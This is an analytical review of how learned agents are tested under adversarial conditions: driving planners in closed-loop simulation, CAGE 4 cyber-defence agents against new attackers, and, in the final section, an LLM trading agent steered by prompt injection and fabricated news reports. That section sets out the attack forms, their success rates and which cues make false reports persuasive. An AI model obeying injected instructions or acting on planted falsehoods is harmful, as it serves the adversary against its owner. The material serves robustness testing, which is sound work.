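A planner trained by imitation learns from the situations that human drivers got into. Those drivers rarely drift half a metre towards the kerb, so the training data contain few examples of how to return from there. A small error can therefore put the planner in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic result, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose that each step of a drive has a cost between 0 and 1, and that a policy $\pi$ departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

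$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 10. If errors did not affect later situations, it would be at most $T\varepsilon = 0.1$.

To see where the square comes from, suppose that the car does everything wrong after its first error. The chance that it has made an error by step $t$ is about $t\varepsilon$, and adding this up over all the steps gives roughly $T^2\varepsilon/2$ wrong steps, or about 5 out of 100.

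This bound is a worst case. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps take only ten seconds. Over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, the highest possible cost, so it is no longer informative. Real cars can often recover, and the same paper gives a milder bound for that case. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 in the example if $u$ is 5. But the tester has to measure this error rate in the situations that the car's own driving leads to, and an open-loop test does not include them.

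*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recordings. When a model called garage started from positions inside the junction that the human driver had reached, its plan strayed more than a metre sideways from the human path on 2% to 3% of frames. This rose to 12% when garage drove on from its own positions.

Four published models planned successfully for 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models passed only 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was looser. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. Nine in ten failed turns involved no collision with another vehicle, so most of these failures would have happened on an empty road.

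Further experiments point to small heading errors inside the junction as a cause of failed turns. Gao and colleagues took 88 turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entry. Rotating it towards one side made 22 of the turns fail, though the side differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while turning the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. The correction requires knowing the human's path, so it helps diagnose the failures but is not a practical way to fix them.

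Errors do not always grow, however. A car that drifts on a straight road usually steers back. In one simulator, four of the models passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns of the same length.

Some of the gap has other causes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can match the recording closely and still be hard for the controller to follow. Pass rates also vary widely between simulators. A model called WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns on one and 9% on another, and models did best on the simulator their developers had used. A closed-loop pass rate therefore measures how a planner performs in a particular simulator, so a buyer should want results from more than one simulator.

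### Whether fixed tests are worthless

Results like these have led some people to dismiss open-loop tests altogether. To check whether that was justified, Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested in both open and closed loop. For seven planners, the rank correlation between distance error and the closed-loop score was −0.36. (The ranks in their table give a weaker correlation, about −0.14.) A useful measure would have a correlation near −1, because lower error is better. For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.90, and the two scores ranked only three of the 28 pairs of planners in opposite orders.

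The samples are very small, so the 95% intervals are wide. Under the usual approximation, they are roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the NAVSIM correlation and −0.9 to 0.55 for the distance-error correlation. The first is good evidence that NAVSIM scores carry some information about closed-loop driving, but the second is too wide to rule out that distance error does too. The two comparisons also used different planners and scoring rules.

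The NAVSIM correlation depends heavily on the wide range of planners in the sample. Among the four with the highest NAVSIM scores, it falls to 0.6. Buyers usually choose among the top planners, where the score is least useful. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, so some of the reversals could be due to chance.

The planner SafeDrive shows the clearest reversal, coming third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since it had the best safety scores but made less progress than the two leaders. Their explanation is unconvincing because two of the planners that overtook it, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, had even lower progress scores. The scoring rules behind the comparison also count slow driving separately from the main score.

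*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of NAVSIM. DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM but only 0.349 out of 1 on AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator in which the other cars replay recordings. The garage model scored lower on NAVSIM, at 88.6, but higher on AlpaSim, at 0.774. Across the six planners with both scores, those that ranked higher on NAVSIM tended to rank lower on AlpaSim (rank correlation −0.6).

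The two planners that did best on AlpaSim had trained in closed loop on the same kind of scenes, which gave them an advantage. Another, openpilot, is a driver-assistance model not designed to turn at junctions. The other three rank in the same order on AlpaSim and NAVSIM. NAVSIM may therefore rank planners with similar training fairly well but miss most of the benefit a planner gets from learning to recover from its own errors.

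Fixed tests are useful for a first selection. They are quick and use real camera images, and a planner that collides in a four-second plan is unlikely to do better over a whole route. But they can't show how often a planner will complete a turn, and they are a poor way to compare planners trained in different ways. Guan and colleagues recommend combining at least one test on real recordings with one in reactive closed-loop traffic.

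### Traffic that follows rules and traffic that learned

Replayed traffic becomes unrealistic as soon as the tested car departs from the recorded drive. If it brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. nuPlan's reactive option uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Vehicles controlled by this formula brake for the tested car, but they never swerve from the centre of their lane, and they often fail to give way at junctions where people would.

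nuPlan-R replaces them with vehicles controlled by a model that learned from recorded traffic. At every step it forecasts how the vehicles would move, given what the car has just done. To save computing, only the vehicles that matter most react, chosen by their distance, relative speed and direction. The rest replay the recording. In simulations of eight seconds, the learned traffic matched the variety of paths in real traffic almost exactly, and its times to collision were much closer to the recorded ones than those of the rule-following vehicles.

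Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenes and a hard set. The table shows their scores out of 100.

| Planner | Random, rules | Random, learned | Hard, rules | Hard, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus learning) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
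| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

On the hard scenes, Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF overtook both PDM planners in the rankings. On the random scenes, the leaders kept their order, although the gap narrowed. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners gain from realistic traffic, but one of them, RasterModel, did slightly worse in it. Learned planners can also do well in rule-following traffic. The one described in *CaRL* (2025), which learned by trial and error, scored 90.6 there, though on a different set of scenes.

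The ranking in learned traffic is not necessarily more accurate than the older one, because each kind of traffic favours planners that resemble it. PDM-Closed uses the Intelligent Driver Model in its own planning, so the rule-following vehicles behave much as it expects. The learned traffic imitates human recordings, as do most of the learned planners. Recorded human drives scored below PDM-Closed in rule-following traffic, which is hard to believe of competent drivers and seems to count against the older ranking. But a recorded drive cannot react, so it will do best in traffic that behaves as the original traffic did.

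Realistic averages also don't show that simulated traffic would react realistically to a planner, because recordings of human driving contain few reactions to a car that hesitates in ways no human would. A planner that ranks high in both kinds of traffic is a safer choice than one that ranks first in only one, but none of these planners ranked high in both on the hard scenes.

### Searching for dangerous traffic

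Ordinary traffic is rarely dangerous, so even a realistic simulation will mostly produce uneventful drives. Testers can instead search for behaviour by other cars that makes the planner fail. But an unconstrained search will find unrealistic crashes, such as one caused by a lorry that jumps sideways.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start with a model that generates ordinary traffic. They run a scene normally and identify the cars that come closest to conflict. A small language model removes candidates that could not plausibly interfere, such as parked cars. The search then alters the movements of the few that are left. In simplified form, it minimizes

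$$\mathbb{E}_{p_u}[\Phi] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities of ordinary and altered traffic, and $\Phi$ decreases as the scene becomes more dangerous. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the altered traffic differs from ordinary traffic, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

They applied the search at the same strength to three planners. The first, a lane-graph planner, follows rules based on a lane map, the second uses the Intelligent Driver Model, and the third, BITS, is partly learned.

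| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-graph | 51.43% | 2.1 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 51.43% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS | 25.71% | 19.7 m/s |

BITS failed half as often as the other two planners, but its average collision happened at about 71 km/h, compared with about 8 km/h for theirs. Energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash at BITS's average speed carries more than 80 times as much energy. Ranking the planners by failure rate alone would favour BITS, even though its crashes were by far the worst. In the search, the lane-graph planner was mostly hit from the side, probably because it holds its lane when another car cuts in.

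The figures are averages over seven random seeds and are consistent with as few as 35 runs per planner, with 18, 18 and 9 collisions. Runs that share a scene are not independent, and even if they were, the difference would be only just statistically significant with so few runs.

The rates also depend on how hard the tester searches, so they don't estimate how often these planners would crash on a road. In a related experiment, apparently with the lane-graph planner, collisions occurred in 3.57% of runs when the search used only terms that keep the traffic feasible, 51.43% when it also used terms that favor danger, and 87.86% when it used the danger terms without the feasibility terms. Failure rates are comparable only between planners tested with the same search and settings.

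### Whether it could happen, and whether the car could have avoided it

A planner's failure in a generated scene counts against it only if the scene could happen in real traffic and a good driver could have handled it.

Some checks on the first condition are simple, such as whether vehicles stay on the road and within the limits of their brakes and tyres. Guo and colleagues report that a vehicle left the road in 0.14% of their runs on one dataset, compared with 3.31% for STRIVE, an earlier method that found nearly as many collisions. They also compare speeds and other aspects of movement in the generated traffic with those in real traffic, but this comparison averages over many vehicles and can miss a single impossible swerve.

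The divergence in the formula provides a check on rarity. If the search makes an event certain that has probability $p$ in ordinary traffic, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_0) \ge \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

Forcing an event with a one-in-a-million chance requires a divergence of at least 13.8. Setting a maximum divergence therefore also limits how rare the forced event can be. The weakness is that $p$ comes from the traffic model, which has the least data on rare events.

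Engineers in industry share this concern. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 testing methods to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners repeatedly questioned whether generated scenes were realistic, and preferred methods that learn from real traffic or restrict what the search may change. They thought highly of CCTest, which addresses the second condition by calculating the hardest scene a car could still manage, given its braking and acceleration. Differences between planners are clearest near that limit.

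A rough calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose that a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes half a second to respond and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If a van pulls out and blocks the road 30 metres ahead, the planner should avoid a collision. If the van appears 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no planner could avoid one from that moment on. The tester can still compare impact speeds, since full braking would cut the speed to about 9 m/s before the collision.

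The result depends on when the calculation starts. If the van had been waiting visibly at a side road, a careful driver might have slowed to 10 m/s, and at that speed the car needs only about 13 metres to stop. The 20-metre scene would then count against the planner. Testers should start the calculation when the danger first became visible, not when the other vehicle moved.

Another way to judge whether a scene is too hard is to have a reference driver try it, but that driver must be able to react to other vehicles. In a quarter of the scenarios in HUGSIM, one of the simulators used in *LaWanle*, a scripted vehicle steers to hit the car being tested. Gao and colleagues report that recorded human drives scored 0.88 without scripted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The lower score doesn't show that a human would have crashed, because a recording can't react to the scripted vehicle. If several good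 planners or human drivers in a simulator all fail, the scene is probably too hard to be informative.

Even a plausible, avoidable failure may be too rare to matter much. Most drivers do not want to cause a crash, so the frequency of a dangerous situation is relevant in a way that it isn't for a network under attack. (Someone who deliberately misleads a car's predictor is a separate problem.) One of the methods that Song and colleagues reviewed estimates this frequency by breaking a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. If $F_1$ is a mildly risky situation, $F_2$ a riskier one within it, and so on up to the failure $F_m$, then

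$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

With six steps of probability 0.1 each, the failure has a probability of one in a million. If each step takes 1,000 simulated drives, the tester needs about 6,000 drives, whereas random sampling would need about a million on average to find one failure. The practitioners already used similar techniques but found them hard to apply when a scene has many variables. The estimate depends on the traffic model at every step, so if the model makes drivers slightly too polite, the error multiplies from step to step.

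## Testing cyber-defence agents against new attackers

An intruder on a computer network, unlike most drivers, wants the agent to fail. How a defence agent responds to alarms may depend on the habits of the attacker it trained against, so its responses need testing as well as its detector. Almost all the evidence on this comes from simulators. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, write that they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

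### What a defender sees and does

CAGE Challenge 4 began as a 2024 contest, supported by a research programme of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and has since become the usual benchmark for teams of trained defence agents. Five agents each protect one segment of a simulated network while simulated staff work on it. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases, and the most important part of the network changes between phases. The number of machines varies between episodes.

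Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, list what each defender observes. It knows the mission phase and which parts of the network it has cut off. For each machine in its own segment it has two flags, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. Some alerts are false, and some attacks raise none. The main actions take different lengths of time:

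| Action | Effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts (the default) | 1 |
| Analyse | Looks for malware on one machine | 2 |
| Remove | Tries to delete the attacker's processes and files | 3 |
| Restore | Resets a machine to a known good state, which interrupts its users | 5 |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker touches it | 2 |
| Block or allow traffic | Closes or reopens the connection to another zone | 1 |

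The reward consists of penalties for work staff lose, services they can't reach and damage the attacker completes. Each use of Restore subtracts another point. A perfect score is zero, and a team that does nothing scores about −6,600.

### Why a scripted attacker hardly changes the world

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the agent, including the attacker, as Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) stress in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, guidelines from a workshop of 25 experts. The default attacker in CAGE 4 picks its actions from a table of fixed probabilities. For example, when it has limited control of a machine in an area it has not yet scanned, it tries to gain full control half of the time and looks for other machines the other half.

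Let $T$ give the simulator's response to an action $a$ by the defender and an action $b$ by the attacker, and let $\rho$ be the attacker's table. The defender then faces the probabilities

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

If $\rho$ never changes, neither does $P$, so the environment is stationary even though it contains an attacker. For any one defender, however, it is only nearly stationary, because the other four defenders are also learning during training and because the defender can't see all of $s$, so the same alerts can mean different things at different times.

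A different attacker means a different $\rho$, and so a different environment. Even the order of moves can matter. McFadden and colleagues trained a MiniCAGE defender that always moved before the attacker, and its score fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The score of a defender trained with the attacker moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed.

### Two good defenders and a changed attacker

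Rice and colleagues audited CAGE 4 using the two defenders whose code and trained models are public. KEEP represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert uses a hierarchy of policies. Both scored close to their published results. KEEP averaged −191.3 over four sets of runs, compared with a published −193.7, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.3, compared with −129.5.

They then wrote a second attacker by hand, called Wrecker. It has the same actions as the stock attacker but takes over machines faster, explores less, does more damage and tends to return to machines it already controls. Each defender played 100 episodes against each attacker, with the same 100 environment seeds for every pairing. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, so both lost about six times as much.

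Testing against intermediate attackers helps locate the cause. The table shows KEEP's score as the attacker puts more weight on machines it already fully controls when choosing where to act next.

| Attacker | Weight on machines already controlled | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | None | −187 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities | None | −317 |
| Same | 4% | −325 |
| Same | 16% | −539 |
| Same | 32% | −773 |
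| Same | 48% | −928 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,116 |

Wrecker's speed and preference for damage account for about 130 of the 928 points that KEEP lost. KEEP lost the rest only when the attacker also kept returning to the same machines. The audit does not include an attacker that had this habit but used the stock probabilities, so the habit might do less harm on its own. Returning to the same machines is a small change in behaviour and does not require a more capable intruder.

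Wrecker is a harder opponent as well as an unfamiliar one, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole sixfold loss. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP further training against Wrecker three times, and its score improved by only about 26 to 109 points, though longer training might have helped more. Much of the damage was still avoidable in principle. According to figures in the audit, a simple rule based on which machines the attacker actually held would have scored about −275 against Wrecker. No real defender has that information, but the rule's score suggests that KEEP's main difficulty was identifying where to act.

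New attackers can also be easier to defend against. KEEP did better against seven of eight attackers from *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing cyber-defence agents, than against the stock attacker.

### Weak defenders and mismeasured ones

CAGE 4 has a flaw that changes a defender's score even when events on the network stay the same. This is a measurement error, which is different from a weak defender allowing more damage to the network than it should.

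Because a Restore takes five steps, a defender can give a new order before the old one is finished. The simulator then discards the new order without an error message, but it still deducts the point if that order was a Restore. The standard observation doesn't show that the defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers added a check for it.

When Rice and colleagues switched the checks off, H-MARL's score fell from −136 to −282, although it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The whole difference came from penalties for 146 discarded Restores per episode. Judged by score alone, H-MARL without the checks would seem half as good. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −287, again almost entirely because of the penalties.

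The penalty for Restores also affects comparisons between defenders that do wait. It makes up 41% of KEEP's loss against the stock attacker and 27% of H-MARL's. KEEP and H-MARL are 51 points apart in total, but about 11 points apart without the penalty. Penalising Restores is reasonable, since resetting a machine interrupts someone's work, but the benchmark's published reward tables leave the penalty out.

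The penalty for using Restore does not explain why KEEP and H-MARL did so much worse against Wrecker. Both used Restore about as often against Wrecker as against the stock attacker, so the penalty was a small part of their larger loss. Without the penalty, KEEP's loss was more than nine times as large against Wrecker as against the stock attacker, and H-MARL's was about eight times as large. The official score therefore understated how much worse they did.

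The flaw at first misled Rice and colleagues themselves. They had written a supervisor, a rule that orders a Restore on compromised machines, to measure how much outside help improves each defender. With the supervisor, KEEP recovered 49% of the loss that Wrecker had added, but H-MARL recovered only 14%, which made H-MARL look much harder to direct. The simulator was discarding orders sent to a busy defender, and H-MARL was busy more often. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, KEEP recovered 67% and H-MARL 59%.

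Chance is another source of mismeasurement. KEEP chooses its actions at random from probabilities that it has learned, and the official test fixes the random seed of the network but not that of the policy. Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 episodes with different policy seeds. The standard deviation due to the policy's own choices was 59.4 points, compared with 21.0 between episodes, so the policy's share of the variance was

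$$\frac{59.4^2}{59.4^2 + 21.0^2} \approx 89\%$$

The 95% interval runs from 72% to nearly 100%, because a few extreme episodes have a large influence. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.4^2 + 21.0^2}{100}} \approx 6.3$$

The top two entries in the original contest were 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could be due to chance. Playing each episode with four policy seeds would lower the standard error to about 3.6 points. Against Wrecker, the standard error is about 32 points, far too small to explain a fall of more than 900.

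How the agent chooses actions and which training run produced it both matter more than the seed used in testing. The same trained KEEP model scored −552 when it always took its most probable action instead of drawing actions at random according to their probabilities. Rice and colleagues also repaired faults in the training program and trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds, and the defenders scored −317, −219 and −190. A good score from one trained model therefore doesn't show that the training method reliably produces good ones.

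### How common the faults are

Rice and colleagues also read five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers. None gave all the details needed to compare the scores: the exact trained model, the random seeds, the spread of scores, the scoring rule and the attacker. All three tables that rank defenders used only the stock attacker.

The wider field has similar problems. McFadden and colleagues checked their 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 faults and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. The figures below include papers that only partly had a fault.

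| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had settled | 71% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 67% |
| No adequate answer to the agent's limited view of the system | 61% |
| Changes in the task not fully dealt with | 55% |
| Over-simplified test environment | 41% |

Two reviewers judged each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear. They also chose papers from leading venues or with many citations, so weaker work may well have more faults. The review leaves out systems with several learning agents, so its findings don't directly cover CAGE 4 teams.

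### A procedure for testing

A tester who wants to know how a defender will cope with new attackers could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the available attackers before training starts. Use some to develop the defender and keep the others for a final test.
2. Choose held-out attackers that differ in speed, targets, preferences and timing, and include some that look easier than the training attackers.
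3. Change the number of machines, the order in which the software lists them and the connections between them. Do this first with a familiar attacker, then with held-out ones.
4. Let an attacker search for the defender's weaknesses within a stated budget.
5. Train the defender several times, and test each version with several policy seeds.
6. Record what the defender ordered, what the simulator carried out and which machines the attacker really controlled.
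7. Report the result for every attacker, with the worst beside the average.

KEEP's results show why the last step matters. Its average over the stock attacker, Wrecker and the eight *Trident* attackers is −234, which looks only a little worse than its published score. Without Wrecker, the average is −136, which looks better. An owner could not tell from either average that KEEP lost 1,116 against Wrecker.

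In MiniCAGE, too, comparing defenders only by their overall scores would hide a difference in their worst results. McFadden and colleagues also trained a defender against a mixture of the two attackers. It scored −60.2 against that mixture, almost the same as the −61.4 of the defender trained only against the attacker that heads straight for the critical server. But its worst result against a single attacker was −79.2, compared with −104.1 for the other defender.

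An owner should not choose a defender on its worst-case performance alone, because an extreme attacker may be unlikely and caution has drawbacks. But average performance is only meaningful if the tester's mix of attackers resembles the real one, and a real attacker can choose whichever approach works best.

#### Searching within a budget

A fixed set of held-out attackers tests only for weaknesses that someone has already thought of. A search can find others by trying many attackers in the simulator and keeping those that do the most damage. Testers should state how many episodes the search may use, how much the attacker knows about the defender and which actions it may take. Without these details, readers can't interpret a report that the search found nothing serious.

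The worst result found in testing is only a lower limit on the possible damage, so a poor search for attackers can make a defender look much safer than it is. In *Trident*, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning increased the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 36%, while an automated search for attackers increased them by 628%. When many attackers are tested, luck can also make one look more damaging than it is, so the tester should rerun the most damaging one on new episodes before reporting its score.

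Go is a cleaner test of what a search can find, because its rules never change and both players see the whole board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that researchers trained to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. These opponents won by exploiting weaknesses in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited those weaknesses before.

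Go programs' weaknesses against opponents trained to exploit them have proved hard to fix. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested several defences, including repeated training against such opponents. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program. So when developers retrain a network defender against the worst attacker found, testers need to search for new attackers, because replaying the old one would show only whether the developers had fixed that weakness.

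In Go, the opponents could play KataGo as often as they liked, but a real intruder may get only a few attempts before someone notices. This is a reason to report results for several limits on the number of attempts, including a low one. The search for attacks that beat the defender is still needed, because an intruder may be able to practise on a copy of it.

#### Keeping the attackers current

Held-out attackers also become outdated. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days, meaning exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consultancy, bases the report's figures on its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

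The figure of −7 days may overstate how often attackers act before a patch is released, because a few very early cases can pull down a mean and both companies sell protection against such attacks. But it does show that a defender can't count on having a patch, or a known description of the attack, in time. Some held-out attackers should therefore get into machines in ways the defender has never encountered, so that it has to respond to what the intruder does next.

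### Defenders that carry over to new networks

Some learned defenders cope with changes, particularly to the network. A conventional defender takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, with certain positions reserved for each machine. Adding a machine makes the list too long, and reordering the machines may cause the defender to confuse a laptop with a server.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the design behind KEEP. Each machine is a node in a graph, and each line of communication is an edge. A graph neural network combines each machine's features with those of its neighbours, using the same learned weights for every machine, and then scores each possible action on each machine. A new machine adds more actions to score, but the same weights still apply, so the defender needs no retraining.

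The graph-based defender trained on one random network of 40 machines in a simple simulator and was tested on 50 new networks of the same size. It scored 0.996, where 1 means the attacker never took over a machine. Two earlier defenders with conventional inputs scored 0.17 and 0.20. The advantage was less consistent on smaller networks, where the graph-based defender scored 0.82 with 10 machines and 0.56 with 20.

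In CAGE 2, an earlier contest with 13 machines, changing the order of the machines altered the scores of two graph-based defenders by less than 2%. The score of a third, which also used a graph but joined the results into a fixed list at the end, fell to about −1,951, close to the −1,999 that random actions would earn. Using a graph does not protect a defender from such changes if a later stage depends on the order. Even the first two defenders had difficulty when the researchers added eight user machines at once.

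King and colleagues also tested slower attackers, which did nothing on about half of their turns. One of the top entries in the contest had a separate policy for each of the two standard attackers and a rule for choosing between them. Against a slow attacker, the rule selected the wrong policy, and the entry's loss rose by as much as 1,982%. Because a defence can fail even against an attacker that should be easier to stop, a held-out set should include some attackers that look easy.

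The graph-based defender in that comparison did as well as before or better, but it was the version with the fixed list, which failed when the machines changed places. Coping with new attackers and with new layouts are separate abilities, so a tester has to check both in the same defender. The CAGE 4 results fit this pattern, since KEEP handles a newly generated network in every episode and still lost six times as much to Wrecker.

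Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, trained another graph-based defender on the CAGE 2 network, then tested it with users' machines added or removed. Its median results were similar to those of defenders trained separately for each network, but its bad episodes were sometimes worse, particularly on the networks that differed most from the original. All the tests used the same scripted attacker.

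TERLA, which Dudman and Bull developed, goes further in separating the policy from the network. It turns the observation into a graph and compresses the graph into 70 numbers, however large the network is. The policy chooses from five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule identifies that host from the alerts. Dudman and Bull tested TERLA on CAGE 4 over 100 episodes. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement-learning method, which TERLA also uses for its policy.

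| Defenders | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Five standard PPO defenders | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separate TERLA defenders | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA policy in all five segments | −2,048 | 799 |

The 52-point difference between the five standard defenders and the five TERLA defenders could easily be due to chance, since each mean has a standard error of about 90. The single TERLA policy was 777 points better than the standard defenders, a difference of more than six standard errors. It probably benefited from gathering experience in every segment. TERLA defenders acted on 6% to 7% of steps, while the standard ones acted on about a third, so TERLA defenders would disturb staff less.

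This is good evidence that one policy can serve segments of different sizes. It is weaker evidence that the policy would work on unseen networks, because it had trained in all five segments. Dudman and Bull also did not vary the attacker. TERLA's best score is far below those of KEEP and H-MARL on the same benchmark. A company whose network changes every week might still prefer a design like TERLA's to a stronger defender that needs retraining each time, but KEEP offers the same flexibility with about a tenth of the loss.

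## Testing whether false information can steer an agent

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the news agency Associated Press and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, shares in the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in value, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). The market soon recovered, but people who had sold at the bottom were left with their losses.

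Selling would have been reasonable if the report had been true. A trading agent that reads the news can likewise follow its rules exactly and still do what an adversary wants, so testing whether it follows its rules would not reveal the weakness. The adversary here mainly changes the agent's evidence about the world, whereas the attackers in the cyber-defence tests changed what happened on the network.

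### Forbidden instructions and false evidence

An adversary can steer a language-model agent through text by using prompt injection or false evidence. Prompt injection hides an instruction in the text, such as an order to disregard the owner's rules. The owner can forbid the agent to obey such instructions, because it should never take orders from a news feed. False evidence gives no instruction but falsely reports an event of a kind that the agent's legitimate rules require it to act on. If the owner forbade a trading agent to react to reports of fraud, the agent would also fail to react when a real fraud was reported.

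Wang and Saxena compared the two on a simple trading agent consisting of about 130 lines of code and a single call to GPT-4o-mini. For each stock, the agent receives prices, indicators and news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The simulated attacker can only post in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. An attack succeeds if it changes the action or number of shares the agent would otherwise have chosen. Across the study, the agent and its variants made about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks.

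Injected instructions succeeded in 14% of runs, and fabricated news succeeded in 62%. Some of the instructions tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Leaving those out raises the 14% to 16%, which hardly affects the comparison. One of the five kinds of false information is also partly an instruction, because it tells the agent to base its decision only on a few chosen indicators. Without that kind, the 62% becomes 64%.

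The gap is convincing for this agent, but it doesn't show that injected instructions are a minor danger in general. If an agent can only buy, sell or hold, an attacker has few actions to hijack. An agent that can also send messages or move money is more exposed. Nobody optimized either group of texts, so a determined attacker might make both more effective.

### What made fabricated news work

Concrete false claims, such as an arrest or a resignation, worked best, changing 79% of decisions, while vague claims that opinion had turned changed 51%. Two short texts changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Because repeated runs on one stock are nearly identical, Wang and Saxena count this as only 15 successes, which gives a 95% interval of 78% to 100% for the true rate. In a smaller test, adding as many as 240 other headlines made no difference, but those headlines were general market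 news and none contradicted the false claim.

Signs of credibility also seemed to matter. In one experiment, a false report of a chief executive's arrest changed every decision. When the researchers removed either the source it named or the words that marked it as urgent, it changed none, although the claim was the same. They conclude that a report's form matters more than its content, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one stock and five runs of each version. They also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. If the result holds more widely, removing such cues from the feed would not solve the problem, because genuine breaking news has them too.

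The agent's existing plan affected which kinds of false information changed its decisions. Fake indicator readings changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have left a share alone, but 12% when it was about to buy. The readings suggested that the price would rise, so they could prompt a new purchase but gave no reason to cancel one. Fabricated facts changed 69% of decisions in the first situation and 100% in the second. The two situations involved different companies, which may account for part of the difference.

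In a smaller test, no attack worked when the agent already owned the share. This is weak evidence that the agent can resist false information, because it was going to sell anyway, and false bad news could not change that decision.

Wang and Saxena also tried five strong attacks on larger models, using five stocks and three runs of each combination. The table shows the share of decisions that changed. Two of the five attacks used fabricated facts, so fabricated facts count double in the last column.

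| Model | Fabricated facts | Vague opinion | Fake indicators | Fake agreement among sources | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
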